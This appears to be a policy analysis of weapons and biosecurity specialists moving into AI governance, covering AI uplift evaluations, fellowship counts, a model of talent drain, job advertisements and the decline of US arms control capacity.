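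CLTR predicted in 2024 that people with moderate skills would gain most. Novices would fail even with help, and the most capable groups could already do terrible things without it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Moulange, described this as an S-shaped curve, which a simple model can illustrate. Let s be a person's skill at some difficult laboratory project, and let the chance of success be:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s)

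Suppose that an AI model adds 1 to everyone's skill. The numbers below are invented, but they show the pattern.

| Person or group | Skill without AI | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | −5 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Moderately skilled | −0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| Highly capable | 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The moderately skilled person gains about 24 percentage points and the others gain about one. This supports Moulange, but his critics could reply that if more than about 22 novices try for every moderately skilled person, the AI model would add more successes among novices than among the moderately skilled. Nobody knows the real ratio, and testing AI models can't establish it. A trained biologist might also attempt something much worse than a novice would.

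The public evidence for Moulange's view is suggestive but limited. He says most published trials with novices found little uplift. Anthropic has also run trials with PhD-level biologists. By his account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them no clear advantage in early 2025, while Claude Opus 4 gave them some. With Opus 4.5, at the end of the year, the biologists came close to the level Anthropic had set in advance as a danger sign. But these trials were small, so a few unusually good or bad participants could have changed the results.

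After conversations with GPT-5.5, SecureBio's scientists concluded that its refusals probably limited what a novice could get from it, but that its high-level advice might still help someone experienced. Blocking step-by-step instructions does little to stop a person who mainly needs to know which approach to try.

Anthropic has since moved some way towards Moulange's position. It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model had crossed only the first, but said it was somewhat uncertain about this. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the company already assumes several of its models can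 help people with basic training, so its assessment now focuses on whether the models can replace or speed up experts.

The middle of Moulange's curve still has no threshold of its own. A team of competent biologists has more than basic training, and could become considerably more dangerous without gaining the abilities of a world-class specialist. Anthropic described a similar case when it assessed the earlier Mythos 5. It placed the model below the second threshold, but thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

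Placing a model on this scale also takes a lot of judgement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that most raters thought Mythos 5.1 could do most steps but left narrow gaps. A few rated it as highly as a knowledgeable specialist, and none thought it was a world-leading expert. OpenAI uses a different scale, and its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) rates the August models as "High" in biology and chemistry. A government comparing the two companies would have to work out how the two scales relate.

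Other biosecurity experts doubt that anyone can currently measure uplift well. The Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 50 people from universities, industry and government in June 2025, and several said that testing lagged behind the models. One participant noted that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. Others stressed that success in biology still depends on tacit knowledge, equipment and materials, so a plausible answer from a model may not produce results in a laboratory.

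Moulange agrees that physical skills still matter, but he is frustrated by security experts who call tacit knowledge an insurmountable barrier and have never heard of the virology test. An expert can have long experience with biological weapons without knowing what the latest models can do. He wants companies to keep testing novices while doing much more to measure uplift among experts. That would take more PhD-level biologists as trial participants, but he says there are "only so many PhDs to go around".

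## How many people moved, and how would a drain be measured?

Nobody seems to have counted the weapons and biosecurity specialists who now work on AI. Marina Favaro, Chris McGuire and Jasper Götting moved fully into the field, and there are certainly others. The only evidence of the total is fellowship lists, a few surveys and rough estimates of how many people work in each field. This evidence fits a small number of full moves better than a large one, although most of these sources would miss people who had already left their original field.

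### The size of the fields

Export controls are the easiest field to measure, because the main US licensing office is a government bureau with a known number of posts (585 in 2024). The other fields have no comparable office whose posts can be counted.

For AI governance, an informal tally from September 2025 found the equivalent of about 500 full-time workers in non-technical AI safety, up from about 100 in 2022. The tally covered policy, research and advocacy at 45 organisations, and relied on guesses about how much of each organisation's work concerned AI safety. A researcher at one Cambridge centre thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people attributed to it should have been counted. More importantly here, the tally left out RAND, SecureBio, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the nuclear think tanks, which employ many of the arms control and biosecurity specialists in question.

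Nuclear policy has no headcount, but Ploughshares Fund's *Evolving the Field* (2022) reports on a survey of the international nuclear policy community in December 2021. The date is useful because the movement into AI picked up shortly afterward. The fund sent the survey out widely and got 158 replies. People who were losing interest in the field were probably the least likely to answer.

Funding gives another rough check. Gross's *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* puts philanthropic funding for reducing nuclear risk at $40–50 million a year. At a guessed cost of $150,000 a year per post, including overheads, $45 million would pay for 300 people. This figure excludes people on government salaries, and some grants pay for things other than staff.

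The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* uses a much wider definition, the American nuclear security workforce, which includes weapons laboratories, the military and power plants. Losing five analysts to AI companies would seriously hurt a think tank but would barely change the size of that workforce. Anyone who quotes a percentage therefore needs to say which field they mean.

Biosecurity is no better defined as a field. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a part-time fellowship for people who already have careers, had more than 330 alumni by December 2025. But that is one selective programme, and the United States alone has a few thousand biosafety officers.

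### Counting fellows

That fellowship publishes a yearly list of its new fellows and their employers, so the employers can be counted. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) is the latest. In the table below, "AI organisation" means a body that works only or mainly on AI. "Mixed organisation" means RAND, SecureBio, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, or one of two research centres at Oxford and Cambridge that study several kinds of catastrophe.

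| Class | Applicants | Fellows | At an AI organisation | At a mixed organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, 2022 | 228 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Johns Hopkins, 2023 | Over 227 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Johns Hopkins, 2024 | About 350 | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Johns Hopkins, 2025 | Over 300 | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| Johns Hopkins, 2026 | Over 270 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | – | 147 | 3 | 11 |

Three of the 147 fellows (2%) worked at an AI organisation when they joined, one each at The Future Society, the UK AI Safety Institute and GovAI. Including the mixed organisations raises the share to nearly 10%. The combined number rose from none in 2023 to five of the 25 fellows in 2026. This may be a real trend, but a couple of different admissions decisions would have changed it a lot.

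The count has two serious weaknesses. It records only where people worked when they entered the programme, so it doesn't show how many of the 2022 class now work on AI. Johns Hopkins also picks people it sees as future leaders in biosecurity, so someone who had given up biosecurity for AI would have little reason to apply.

Employers' names also don't show what people work on. Götting appears in the 2026 list under SecureBio, so he counts as mixed, although he runs its AI group. Richard Moulange appears in the 2025 list under the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but Wiblin (2026) introduces him as its "Senior AI Policy Manager". A fellow at the European Commission could be working on vaccines or on AI rules.

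The count is even lower in two nuclear programmes at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. None of the 20 people in the 2024 class of *Future Arms Control Experts* worked for an AI organisation, and neither did any of the 26 with biographies in the 2026 class of the *Nuclear Scholars Initiative*. This is weak evidence that few people moved, because the programmes recruit people who work on or study nuclear issues and would probably not include a nuclear analyst who had moved to Anthropic.

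The biographies are more useful for finding people who have added AI to their existing work. Two of the 2026 scholars deal with AI in their current nuclear work. Dominic Brennan studies how AI decision-making could affect the security of civilian nuclear sites, and Wesley Odom, at Sandia National Laboratories, works on collaboration between people and AI. Their job titles are "postdoctoral fellow" and "research scientist and engineer", so a search for "AI" in titles would miss both.

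Records of what alumni did later would be better still, but the published ones don't answer the question:

- Scoville Peace Fellowship's *Impact* counts 222 fellowships since 1987 and links to a list of former fellows' later jobs. The list is limited to work related to international peace and security, so a fellow who joined an AI company could simply drop out of it.
- The Horizon Fellowship places people in American government offices and think tanks to work on AI, biotechnology and other technologies. Over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026). That figure isn't split by subject, and some of these people went into biosecurity. One member of the 2025 Johns Hopkins class was a Horizon biosecurity fellow at the Pentagon.
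- Open Philanthropy, a large funder of both AI safety and biosecurity, listed the 15 members of the first class of an earlier technology policy fellowship. It gave their placements, not the jobs they took later.

Another way to measure a drain is to check where people in AI governance came from. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* has biographies of 28 people at an AI policy institute. Only one, Yvette Bourcicot, had represented her country in weapons negotiations, at the United Nations, and she had since worked for Facebook and Airbnb. None of the others had come from a career in nonproliferation, export licensing or biosecurity, but some are interested in those fields' problems. An AI engineer who works on satellite systems is studying tests of models' biological knowledge, and a computer science student is interested in using hardware to verify AI agreements.

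A fellowship class is too small and too weighted towards newcomers to give a reliable estimate for the whole field. Applying the one-in-28 share to the 500 people in the AI governance tally gives about 18 specialists, but one more such fellow would have doubled that to 36, and one fewer would have made it zero. Staff lists at the institutes don't help much either. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 11 new research scholars without their former fields, so readers couldn't tell a missile analyst from a recent philosophy graduate.

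### Why famous examples mislead

Most impressions of the movement come from prominent names, which make it look bigger than it is. Nuclear researchers who join AI companies get invited to speak about the move, unlike colleagues who stay. The same few people then appear on panels and in articles, so it's easy to count them several times. Some of the best-known examples, such as Amandeep Singh Gill and Renata Dwan, also don't fit the claim very well.

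A list of names also has no denominator. Ten departures would cripple a field of 50 and hardly matter to a field of 5,000.

Counting job titles would understate how much time nuclear specialists now give to AI. None of the eleven James Martin Center staff working on AI in 2023 had it in their title. Counting famous movers would instead overstate the number of full moves. These errors don't cancel out, because leaving the old field affects it differently from adding AI to existing work there.

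### A measure of drain

Even a perfect headcount wouldn't measure the drain. A better measure is:

net loss = (people who moved × share who would have stayed × share of their work left undone) − work they still do for the old field

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 people leave a field of 500 for AI, and that 20 of them would otherwise have stayed. Colleagues and recruits take over 60% of the work those 20 did, and the rest goes undone. Together, the 40 who moved still do two person-years of work a year for their old field, by reviewing papers or advising on inspections.

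40 × 0.5 × 0.4 − 2 = 6 person-years a year

That is 1.2% of the field's work, whereas the headcount of 40 out of 500 suggests 8%.

The share who would have stayed and the share of work left undone are the hardest inputs to know. This table varies both and keeps everything else the same:

| Share who would have stayed | 20% of work undone | 40% undone | 80% undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 (0%) | 2 (0.4%) | 6 (1.2%) |
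| 50% | 2 (0.4%) | 6 (1.2%) | 14 (2.8%) |
| 75% | 4 (0.8%) | 10 (2.0%) | 22 (4.4%) |

The same 40 departures can mean no loss to the field or a loss of 22 person-years of work each year, so two people could agree on exactly who moved and still disagree completely about the damage.

#### Who would have stayed?

Many movers would probably have left nuclear policy anyway. N Square's *After Eight* reports that five large American funders had called the field "small, siloed, and shrinking" years before AI companies began hiring from it. After a survey during the pandemic, its organisers concluded that the field was pushing some students out, according to The National Interest's *Tested by Crisis*. The Scoville Peace Fellowship's *The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field* (2026) blames burnout and the loss of friendships at work for the risk of a "generation-sized hole in expertise".

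Gross notes that the MacArthur Foundation provided roughly 30% of philanthropic funding for nuclear risk reduction until it withdrew in 2024. At the guessed cost of $150,000 a post, 30% of $45 million would fund about 90 posts. Any list of movers would include an analyst who lost one of those posts and then took a job in AI, even though the field lost her because MacArthur withdrew.

The same goes for government. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that cuts and reorganisations had shrunk the White House biosecurity team, at times leaving nobody there who worked only on biosecurity. If someone who lost their job this way now tests AI models, AI didn't draw them away from biosecurity. One of the CSIS scholars used to support notifications under New START, a treaty that has since expired.

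A researcher could estimate the share by comparing how many fellows from a programme's 2017 and 2023 classes had left the field three years after joining. If 20% left in both cases, AI has probably changed where people go more than whether they leave. If the figure rose to 30%, the extra ten points would be a first guess at AI's effect, although funding cuts and burnout could explain some of them. The Johns Hopkins lists name 147 people, so looking up their current jobs would probably take weeks.

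#### How much work goes undone?

This share changes over time. Suppose a post stands empty for three months and the replacement then works at half speed for six. The field loses half a year's work in the first year and very little after that. If the employer instead abolishes the post, the field loses a full year's work every year.

A survey would also have to follow each vacancy beyond the first replacement. If a think tank replaces its missile analyst by hiring one from another think tank, the second think tank now has a vacancy. The survey would have to continue until an employer hires someone from outside the field or gives up on the work.

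The work that movers still do for the old field, such as Donoughe's advice to SecureBio, seems easier to measure because they could report their hours. But the two person-years in the example should include only work that people wouldn't have done if they had left for some other reason, since a retired inspector might give advice too. An overestimate could hide a real loss.

A measure of the drain should separately count people who stay in their field but take on AI work. If 60 of the 460 people who remain in the invented field each give one day a week to AI, that adds up to 12 person-years a year, twice the net loss from the 40 who left. The old field may not lose all of that time, but a study that counted only resignations could still miss the larger part of the drain.

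### What the measure leaves out

The measure's worst fault is that it treats every person-year as equal. Suppose five people in a field of 500 know how to run a missile inspection, and two of them leave. The field has lost 0.4% of its people but 40% of those who can run an inspection. Recruits can't easily replace them. As Gross points out, inspections under treaties like New START trained generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats, and nobody can learn the work that way any more.

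Senior people also train others. If an experienced safeguards inspector leaves and her employer fills the post at once, the measure shows no loss, even if the next three recruits learn more slowly because she isn't there to correct them. The effect would show up in their work, perhaps years later, and nobody would connect it with her departure.

A count of people who move misses those who would have entered the field but never did. Suppose 30 graduates would normally join the invented field each year, and three of them now choose AI instead. After five years the field would have up to 15 fewer people, or 3% of its size, which is more than twice the net loss in the main example.

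The Johns Hopkins application figures are slightly reassuring on this point. More people applied for the 2026 class than for the 2022 class, although the number has fallen since 2024. But the fellowship takes people who are already some way into their careers, so a shortage of graduates would show up late in its figures. Comparing the first jobs of new nonproliferation and biosecurity graduates with those of students who graduated before 2022 would reveal a shortage much sooner.

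## Was AI governance short of these skills?

AI governance was probably short of people with some of these skills, but employers seldom say they can't find arms control experts. They more often want people who know how government works or how to secure computer systems.

People who say that AI governance "needed" weapons specialists usually mean that the work needed doing, that too few people could do it, and that hiring from the older fields was the best way to get it done. Each of these claims can be true without the others. A company might badly need a set of virology questions and find plenty of virologists happy to write them. Or there might be almost nobody who can build a tamper-proof monitoring device for a data centre, but hiring a missile inspector wouldn't fix that shortage.

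### Did the work need doing?

The need for these skills is clearest in chip licensing. Once the US government requires a licence for a chip, someone has to decide which applications to approve, even if the policy is bad. The case for testing models for biological risks is also good, because models already outperform most virologists at working out why an experiment failed. The need is less certain for Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute considers pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

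Treaty verification is the hardest to justify, because there is no AI treaty to verify. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people discussed how inspectors could check what data centres are doing. They disagreed about whether having the technology ready would change leaders' minds. One argument was that people who call a slowdown reckless usually fear that a rival would race ahead, and verification would address that fear. The opposing argument was that governments currently think the benefits of going faster outweigh the risks, and verification alone won't change that.

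Cankaya's own argument is more like a case for insurance. If leaders suddenly became alarmed about AI, they would have little time to act, and they could rely on verification only if engineers had already developed it. This is convincing as long as the insurance is cheap, as it has been so far. A hundred people, at a guessed $300,000 each, would cost $30 million a year, about an eighth of BIS's 2026 budget.

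### Job advertisements and pay

Google DeepMind advertised in October 2026 for nuclear experts to test its models. *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that candidates need a doctorate in a field such as plasma physics or nuclear engineering, or equivalent experience. They must also have worked with a US government laboratory and know about policy on "stockpile stewardship, nonproliferation, arms control, or threat reduction". Because any one of these policy areas is enough, a physicist who knows how the United States maintains its old warheads could qualify without having worked on a treaty.

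Google prefers people who can also write tests using "dual use science proxies for weapons topics". This presumably means questions about unclassified physics that a bomb designer would need to understand.

Anthropic had 32 openings in July 2026 for people to prevent misuse of its models, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). Only some were for analysts of nuclear weapons or of chemicals and explosives; others were for specialists in financial scams and cybercrime. The company told Axios that it already employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety.

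Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) describes one of these jobs. The analyst reads real conversations with the model, quickly decides whether a user is doing harmless research or trying to cause harm, and shares on-call duty. Applicants need a degree or experience in a nuclear-related field and must have worked in content moderation or similar enforcement on a large platform. Knowledge of nonproliferation and IAEA safeguards is preferred but not required. Read literally, these requirements would exclude a retired IAEA inspector who had never moderated content, although Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every one.

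Other advertisements put more weight on weapons knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Chemist* requires a "comprehensive understanding" of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The Jerusalem Post reported in March 2026 that Anthropic wanted a policy manager with at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. For comparison, the table also includes Google's *Editorial Lead, AI Marketing*, which requires no such knowledge.

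| Post | Knowledge of weapons or treaties | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, nuclear expert | Required | $174,000–252,000, plus 15% bonus |
| Google DeepMind, chemist | Required | $166,000–244,000, plus bonus |
| Anthropic, nuclear harms analyst | Preferred | $245,000–285,000 |
| Anthropic, chemical weapons policy manager | At least five years' experience | $245,000–285,000 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical risk researcher | Specialist in these risks | $295,000–445,000 |
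| Google, editor for AI marketing | None | $171,000–247,000, plus 20% bonus |

These salaries are high, but they don't show that weapons experts are scarce. At the midpoint of each range and with a full bonus, Google's nuclear expert would earn about $245,000 and its marketing editor about $251,000. Anthropic offers the same range for its nuclear analyst and its chemical weapons manager, although it asks for much more specialised experience for the manager's job. That looks like a standard company pay grade. OpenAI's range goes much higher and may include a premium for scarcity, but confirming that would require comparing it with what OpenAI pays its other researchers.

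A job advertisement is good evidence that an employer wants to fill a post and has the money for it, but it doesn't show how many qualified people applied or how long the post stayed empty. Stronger evidence of a shortage would be companies leaving posts vacant for months, dropping their requirements, or raising pay faster for weapons experts than for other staff.

Repeated advertisements are also ambiguous evidence of a shortage. By October 2025, Google was already looking for someone to write nuclear-related tests on a two-year contract (Google DeepMind, *Nuclear Engineer*). It advertised again a year later, perhaps because the team was growing or because it had never filled the first post.

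### What do employers say they lack?

Surveys of hiring managers are more direct evidence, though most cover AI safety organisations in general. The 38 leaders surveyed for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) had trouble finding people with policy experience, good chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. But they thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty for someone entering AI policy, far less than the 25 years an arms control veteran might have.

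MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. For governance jobs, these employers and funders most lacked people who knew policy and had worked inside government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and nobody can learn much of that from reading. Only a minority of the interviews were about governance, so the sample is fairly small.

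BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a similar ideal candidate for a policy lead: someone who has worked directly with government, has a strong network there and can turn technical research into clear memos. The candidate doesn't need years of experience in AI safety.

The shortage these employers describe is mainly of government experience. This favours people from arms control and export control, who have often spent years in or around government, but it would favour a former congressional aide or a trade official about as much.

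Earlier interviews suggested a more technical gap. Clarke (2023), in *Some talent needs in AI governance*, found that expertise in hardware, information security and machine learning would be valuable. The people in shortest supply were technical researchers who could make a vague question precise enough to answer.

Job advertisements since then fit both accounts. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of postings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Information security was among the main skills for 48.7% of the 645 postings at AI companies, and policy for only 14%. At public bodies, policy was among the main skills for 54.9% of postings. More than half of those public postings were at Britain's AI Security Institute, which hires many engineers, and without it the policy share rises to about 75%.

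However, the job board has no label for knowledge of weapons. A virologist's post might appear under "research" or "other", so Zurek's figures can't show how often employers wanted virologists. Many organisations also fill senior posts without advertising them, and a veteran negotiator would be most likely to apply for those posts.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews this kind of evidence and finds surprisingly little on governance that is public and current. Some newer, unpublished data points to a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. At least a few of the 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work took fewer fellows than they had room for, although most had plenty of applicants. That could mean too few applicants were good enough, or that the organisers set their standards too high.

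There are reasons to discount some of these complaints. Managers nearly everywhere report shortages. In a survey by the consulting and recruitment firm Robert Half, reported by HR Dive, only 6% of American hiring managers said they had the people they needed for their most important projects. BlueDot and MATS run training programmes, so they have an interest in finding that AI safety needs more trained people. BlueDot also notes that the small organisations it spoke to can't match the salaries of big technology companies, so part of their problem is money.

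The way employers hire also makes the shortage worse. MATS found that organisations have too few senior staff to train newcomers, so they look for people who need little supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. An inspector from Vienna may not know anyone who could recommend them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people who called entering AI safety their most complicated career change. They had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as policy, law and technology. If experienced people want to join but struggle to get in, a lack of candidates can't be the whole problem.

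The best evidence of a shortage is in AI verification. Cankaya calls the field "still tiny" and says a lack of talent and funding is holding it back. He thinks one person with the right skills could make a noticeable difference. He was recruiting when he wrote this, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but the field probably is short of people, since its planning meeting fits in one room.

### Shortages inside government

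Axios concludes that talent is "flocking to the private sector instead of government". It bases this on the companies' job advertisements and gives no count of people who have moved. The claim is plausible, though, because the US government can't pay most civil servants more than about $200,000, and Anthropic's pay range for a nuclear analyst starts well above that.

GAO found that 52 of the 585 funded posts at BIS, the export control bureau, were empty at the end of the 2024 financial year. That is about 9%, and the vacancies were spread evenly across the bureau's main offices. The figure understates the shortage if Congress funded too few posts. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's advice to plan the bureau's workforce for the long term, but until it does, nobody can say how many chip engineers or licensing officers BIS is missing.

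The bureau's staffing has since become a political issue. Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reported in April that staff departures, licensing delays and a lack of policy direction threatened the president's plan to sell more AI chips abroad. In a July letter on the Senate Banking Committee website, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Commerce Department had lost about 20% of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, and she asked how many of those departures were from BIS.

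Her letter also contains evidence that a lack of expertise wasn't always the problem. It cites reports that BIS had refused to add more than 100 companies to the Entity List after officials had flagged them as security risks, so someone evidently had the skills to identify them. In a comment published by her office in April, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove blamed much of BIS's dysfunction on its leaders' "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff". Both women are Democrats criticising a Republican administration, but if they are even partly right, hiring more specialists would achieve little until the bureau's leaders listened to the ones they have.

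### Who else could have done the work?

Hardware security engineers would have been the best hires for most of the work on AI verification. Most of the Berkeley participants agreed on a basic design. A data centre's owner would declare what its computers were doing, and inspectors would check the declaration using devices outside the AI chips, such as network taps, and a separate group of computers that could send out very little data. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, which would remove one of the main obstacles to checking a cap on training runs.

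Each part of this design raises questions that only an engineer can answer. For example, a network tap built from a programmable network card is easier to experiment with, but one built from a chip that engineers can rewire might be more secure. The monitoring equipment also must not give a foreign intelligence service a new way into the data centre.

Cankaya's list of the people the field needs reflects this. It includes ten kinds of engineer and scientist, from cryptographers to people who build hardware for high-frequency trading. Arms control veterans appear in a separate list of four, alongside diplomats and people who know China's AI industry. Engineers are likely to notice missing engineers first, so the list may understate the need for negotiators. But until governments start to negotiate, a few veterans working part-time could probably supply most of the advice the engineers need.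 Panda and McKeon already offer some of it while still working in nuclear policy.

AI engineers who learn policy could do another large part of the work. They are well placed to define a training run, build software for model tests, or explain to officials why a limit based on a chip's speed will soon be out of date. If the leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed are right, a few years of policy experience would be enough for many of these jobs. Engineers can also learn from studies of the nuclear record, such as Baker's. But an engineer who has only read about inspections would still be a poor choice to negotiate one, and policy training would not help an engineer judge a model's answer to a virology question.

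Companies have hired partly for these skills. Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, a technical research role on nuclear and radiological risks in a team that also deals with cyberattacks and other dangers.

Short consultancies work well for writing test questions. Google DeepMind compares its nuclear engineer's work to writing exams, and SecureBio's virologists did a similar job in a few days each. Consultants are less useful for the work that follows. DeepMind's chemist will also brief the executives who decide whether to release a model, and help engineers improve its safeguards. That takes someone who knows the company and will still be there for the next release. Google has compromised on a 12-month contract, which gives the chemist time to learn the job but also makes it easier to return to chemistry afterwards.

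Agreements with national laboratories make most sense where the work involves nuclear secrets. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nonproliferation Nuclear Engineer Postdoctoral Researcher* describes a division that develops ways to detect and monitor nuclear fuel activities and nuclear explosions, mainly for NNSA, the Energy Department and other agencies. The division's staff could check an AI company's tests for nuclear risks without changing employer. But the laboratory was recruiting in September 2026, so an agreement that took up much of its scientists' time could leave other nuclear work undone.

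Working through a laboratory would also partly answer an objection to this kind of hiring. The technology researcher Stephanie Hare, quoted by DIGIT, asks whether it is "ever safe" to use AI systems to handle sensitive information about explosives and radiological weapons, and points out that no treaty or other regulation covers such work. Government scientists could at least control which secrets a company saw. DeepMind's preference for unclassified proxies reduces the same risk but makes the tests less realistic.

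A laboratory couldn't easily take over Anthropic's daily enforcement work, because its staff would have to read private conversations on a company's behalf at short notice, so a full-time employee with nuclear knowledge is hard to replace in this role. But even for this job, Anthropic ranks experience of enforcing rules on a large platform above nonproliferation experience, so a content moderator with a physics degree might be a better fit than a career arms control specialist.

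### Did weapons specialists set the agenda?

Some people complain that these specialists had too much influence. On this view, people trained to think about bombs and hostile governments encouraged policymakers to see AI as a weapon and as a contest between the United States and China. Policymakers then paid less attention to discrimination, workplace surveillance and lost jobs, even though these affect far more people today.

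There is some truth to this. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in their safety frameworks, but none for discrimination. Specialists also have a professional interest in the dangers they know best, and once a company has built a team and tests around those dangers, it will probably keep measuring them.

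It is much harder to show that the specialists caused this, because executives and ministers chose the priorities and then recruited people to work on them. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long warned about misuse of AI, and in a January 2026 essay he named biological attacks as his greatest worry. A company run by someone with that view would have looked for biologists even if none had lobbied for the job. Chris McGuire is a partial exception because he came from nuclear arms control and then helped design the chip controls, but the administration he worked for had already decided to compete with China over technology.

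The companies also hire people to deal with other harms. On 10 July 2026, two days before the date on the nuclear listing, Anthropic published the job listings *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026). This answers only part of the complaint, since neither title concerns discrimination or employment.

Most of the work on those subjects is done by lawyers and personnel managers, who are unlikely to apply for weapons jobs. In CHRO Association's *AI governance is employers' top worry for 2026, above DEI and immigration*, a survey with 303 responses from such people, 79% expected lawsuits over AI in the next year. Their main concerns were data privacy (49%) and discrimination or bias (45%). The share with a formal AI policy had risen from 38% in 2025 to 68%. So this part of AI governance grew quickly while the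 weapons specialists were arriving, although employers' fear of lawsuits is a poor substitute for government attention. That fear also does little to protect jobs, since 20% of respondents said their organisations had cut hiring or were doing so.

Nuclear analysts and employment lawyers rarely compete for the same posts, but their subjects compete for legislators' time and foundations' money. A useful test would compare the number of hearings, bills and grants on discrimination or jobs before and after 2022. If those numbers did not fall while spending on weapons risks grew, the arms control and biosecurity experts added to AI governance without displacing this other work.

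The charge of encouraging rivalry fits some of the specialists better than others. Export controls deny a rival something, and the officials who run them have treated China as an opponent in AI because their job requires it. Arms control, by contrast, depends on the belief that opponents can make agreements that benefit both. If fewer arms controllers had worked on AI policy, there might well have been more talk of winning the race.

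## Did the movement weaken arms control and nuclear nonproliferation?

The movement into AI has probably done little damage to arms control so far. The field has lost a lot of people and money in the past few years, but most of the losses with a known cause came from government layoffs and departing funders. The movement could do more harm later if governments start negotiating again after their former experts have settled into AI jobs.

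### The field in 2026

New START expired in February, leaving the world without enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s, according to *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026). The paper cites a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035. In May, the review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty ended without consensus, as the previous two had.

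It's hard to blame either failure on a shortage of experts. New START allowed only one extension, which the Biden administration used in 2021. President Putin later offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two sides worked on a new agreement, but President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). More treaty specialists at the State Department probably wouldn't have changed Trump's mind. The previous two review conferences also failed, in 2015 and August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

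On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Daryl Kimball, the association's director, wants the three leaders to have senior diplomats and experts draw up serious proposals, but the United States has fewer such people than it did two years ago.

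### A decline that began in the 1990s

American arms control has long depended on a "relatively small but key cadre" of experts in the State Department, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). The association says the government has gradually reduced its investment in them since the end of the Cold War.

The United States had a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1961 until 1999, when the Clinton administration folded it into the State Department. In 2005 and 2010, later administrations reorganized the bureaus that had taken over its work, according to Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. The specialists also lost influence. Schwartz and Wier (2025), in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans*, recall that special envoys from outside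 the arms control division often led the important negotiations and sometimes ignored its experts. Both men are former deputy assistant secretaries of state, so they may be describing their own experience.

The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) lists trained staff, organisational routines, professional relationships and "pre-negotiation capacity" among the losses. The last presumably means the ability to work out a position and sound out the other side before formal talks begin. A government can lose much of this while its headcount stays the same.

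### The layoffs of July 2025

In May 2025 the State Department planned to lay off 141 people from its arms control and international security division and expected another 104 to leave voluntarily, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Here's where the State Department is planning its layoffs and changes* (2025). Together, these were about 22% of the division, which implies a staff of around 1,100. Some of the division's staff worked on arms sales and military aid rather than arms control.

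On 11 July 2025, the State Department laid off more than 1,100 civil servants and nearly 250 foreign service officers, according to The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025). Mark Goodman, who wrote the piece, had retired from the department that February after thirty years in nuclear policy. He writes that the cuts eliminated the office for multilateral disarmament diplomacy, leaving nobody with the experience to guide American work at the Conference on Disarmament. They also closed the office that led the nonproliferation bureau's efforts to contain nuclear threats from Iran and North Korea.

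An unnamed officer gave a similar account in The Foreign Service Journal (2025). The officer's office had worked to keep materials useful for weapons of mass destruction away from Iran and terrorist groups. The department cut the office but spared equivalent offices in the same bureau.

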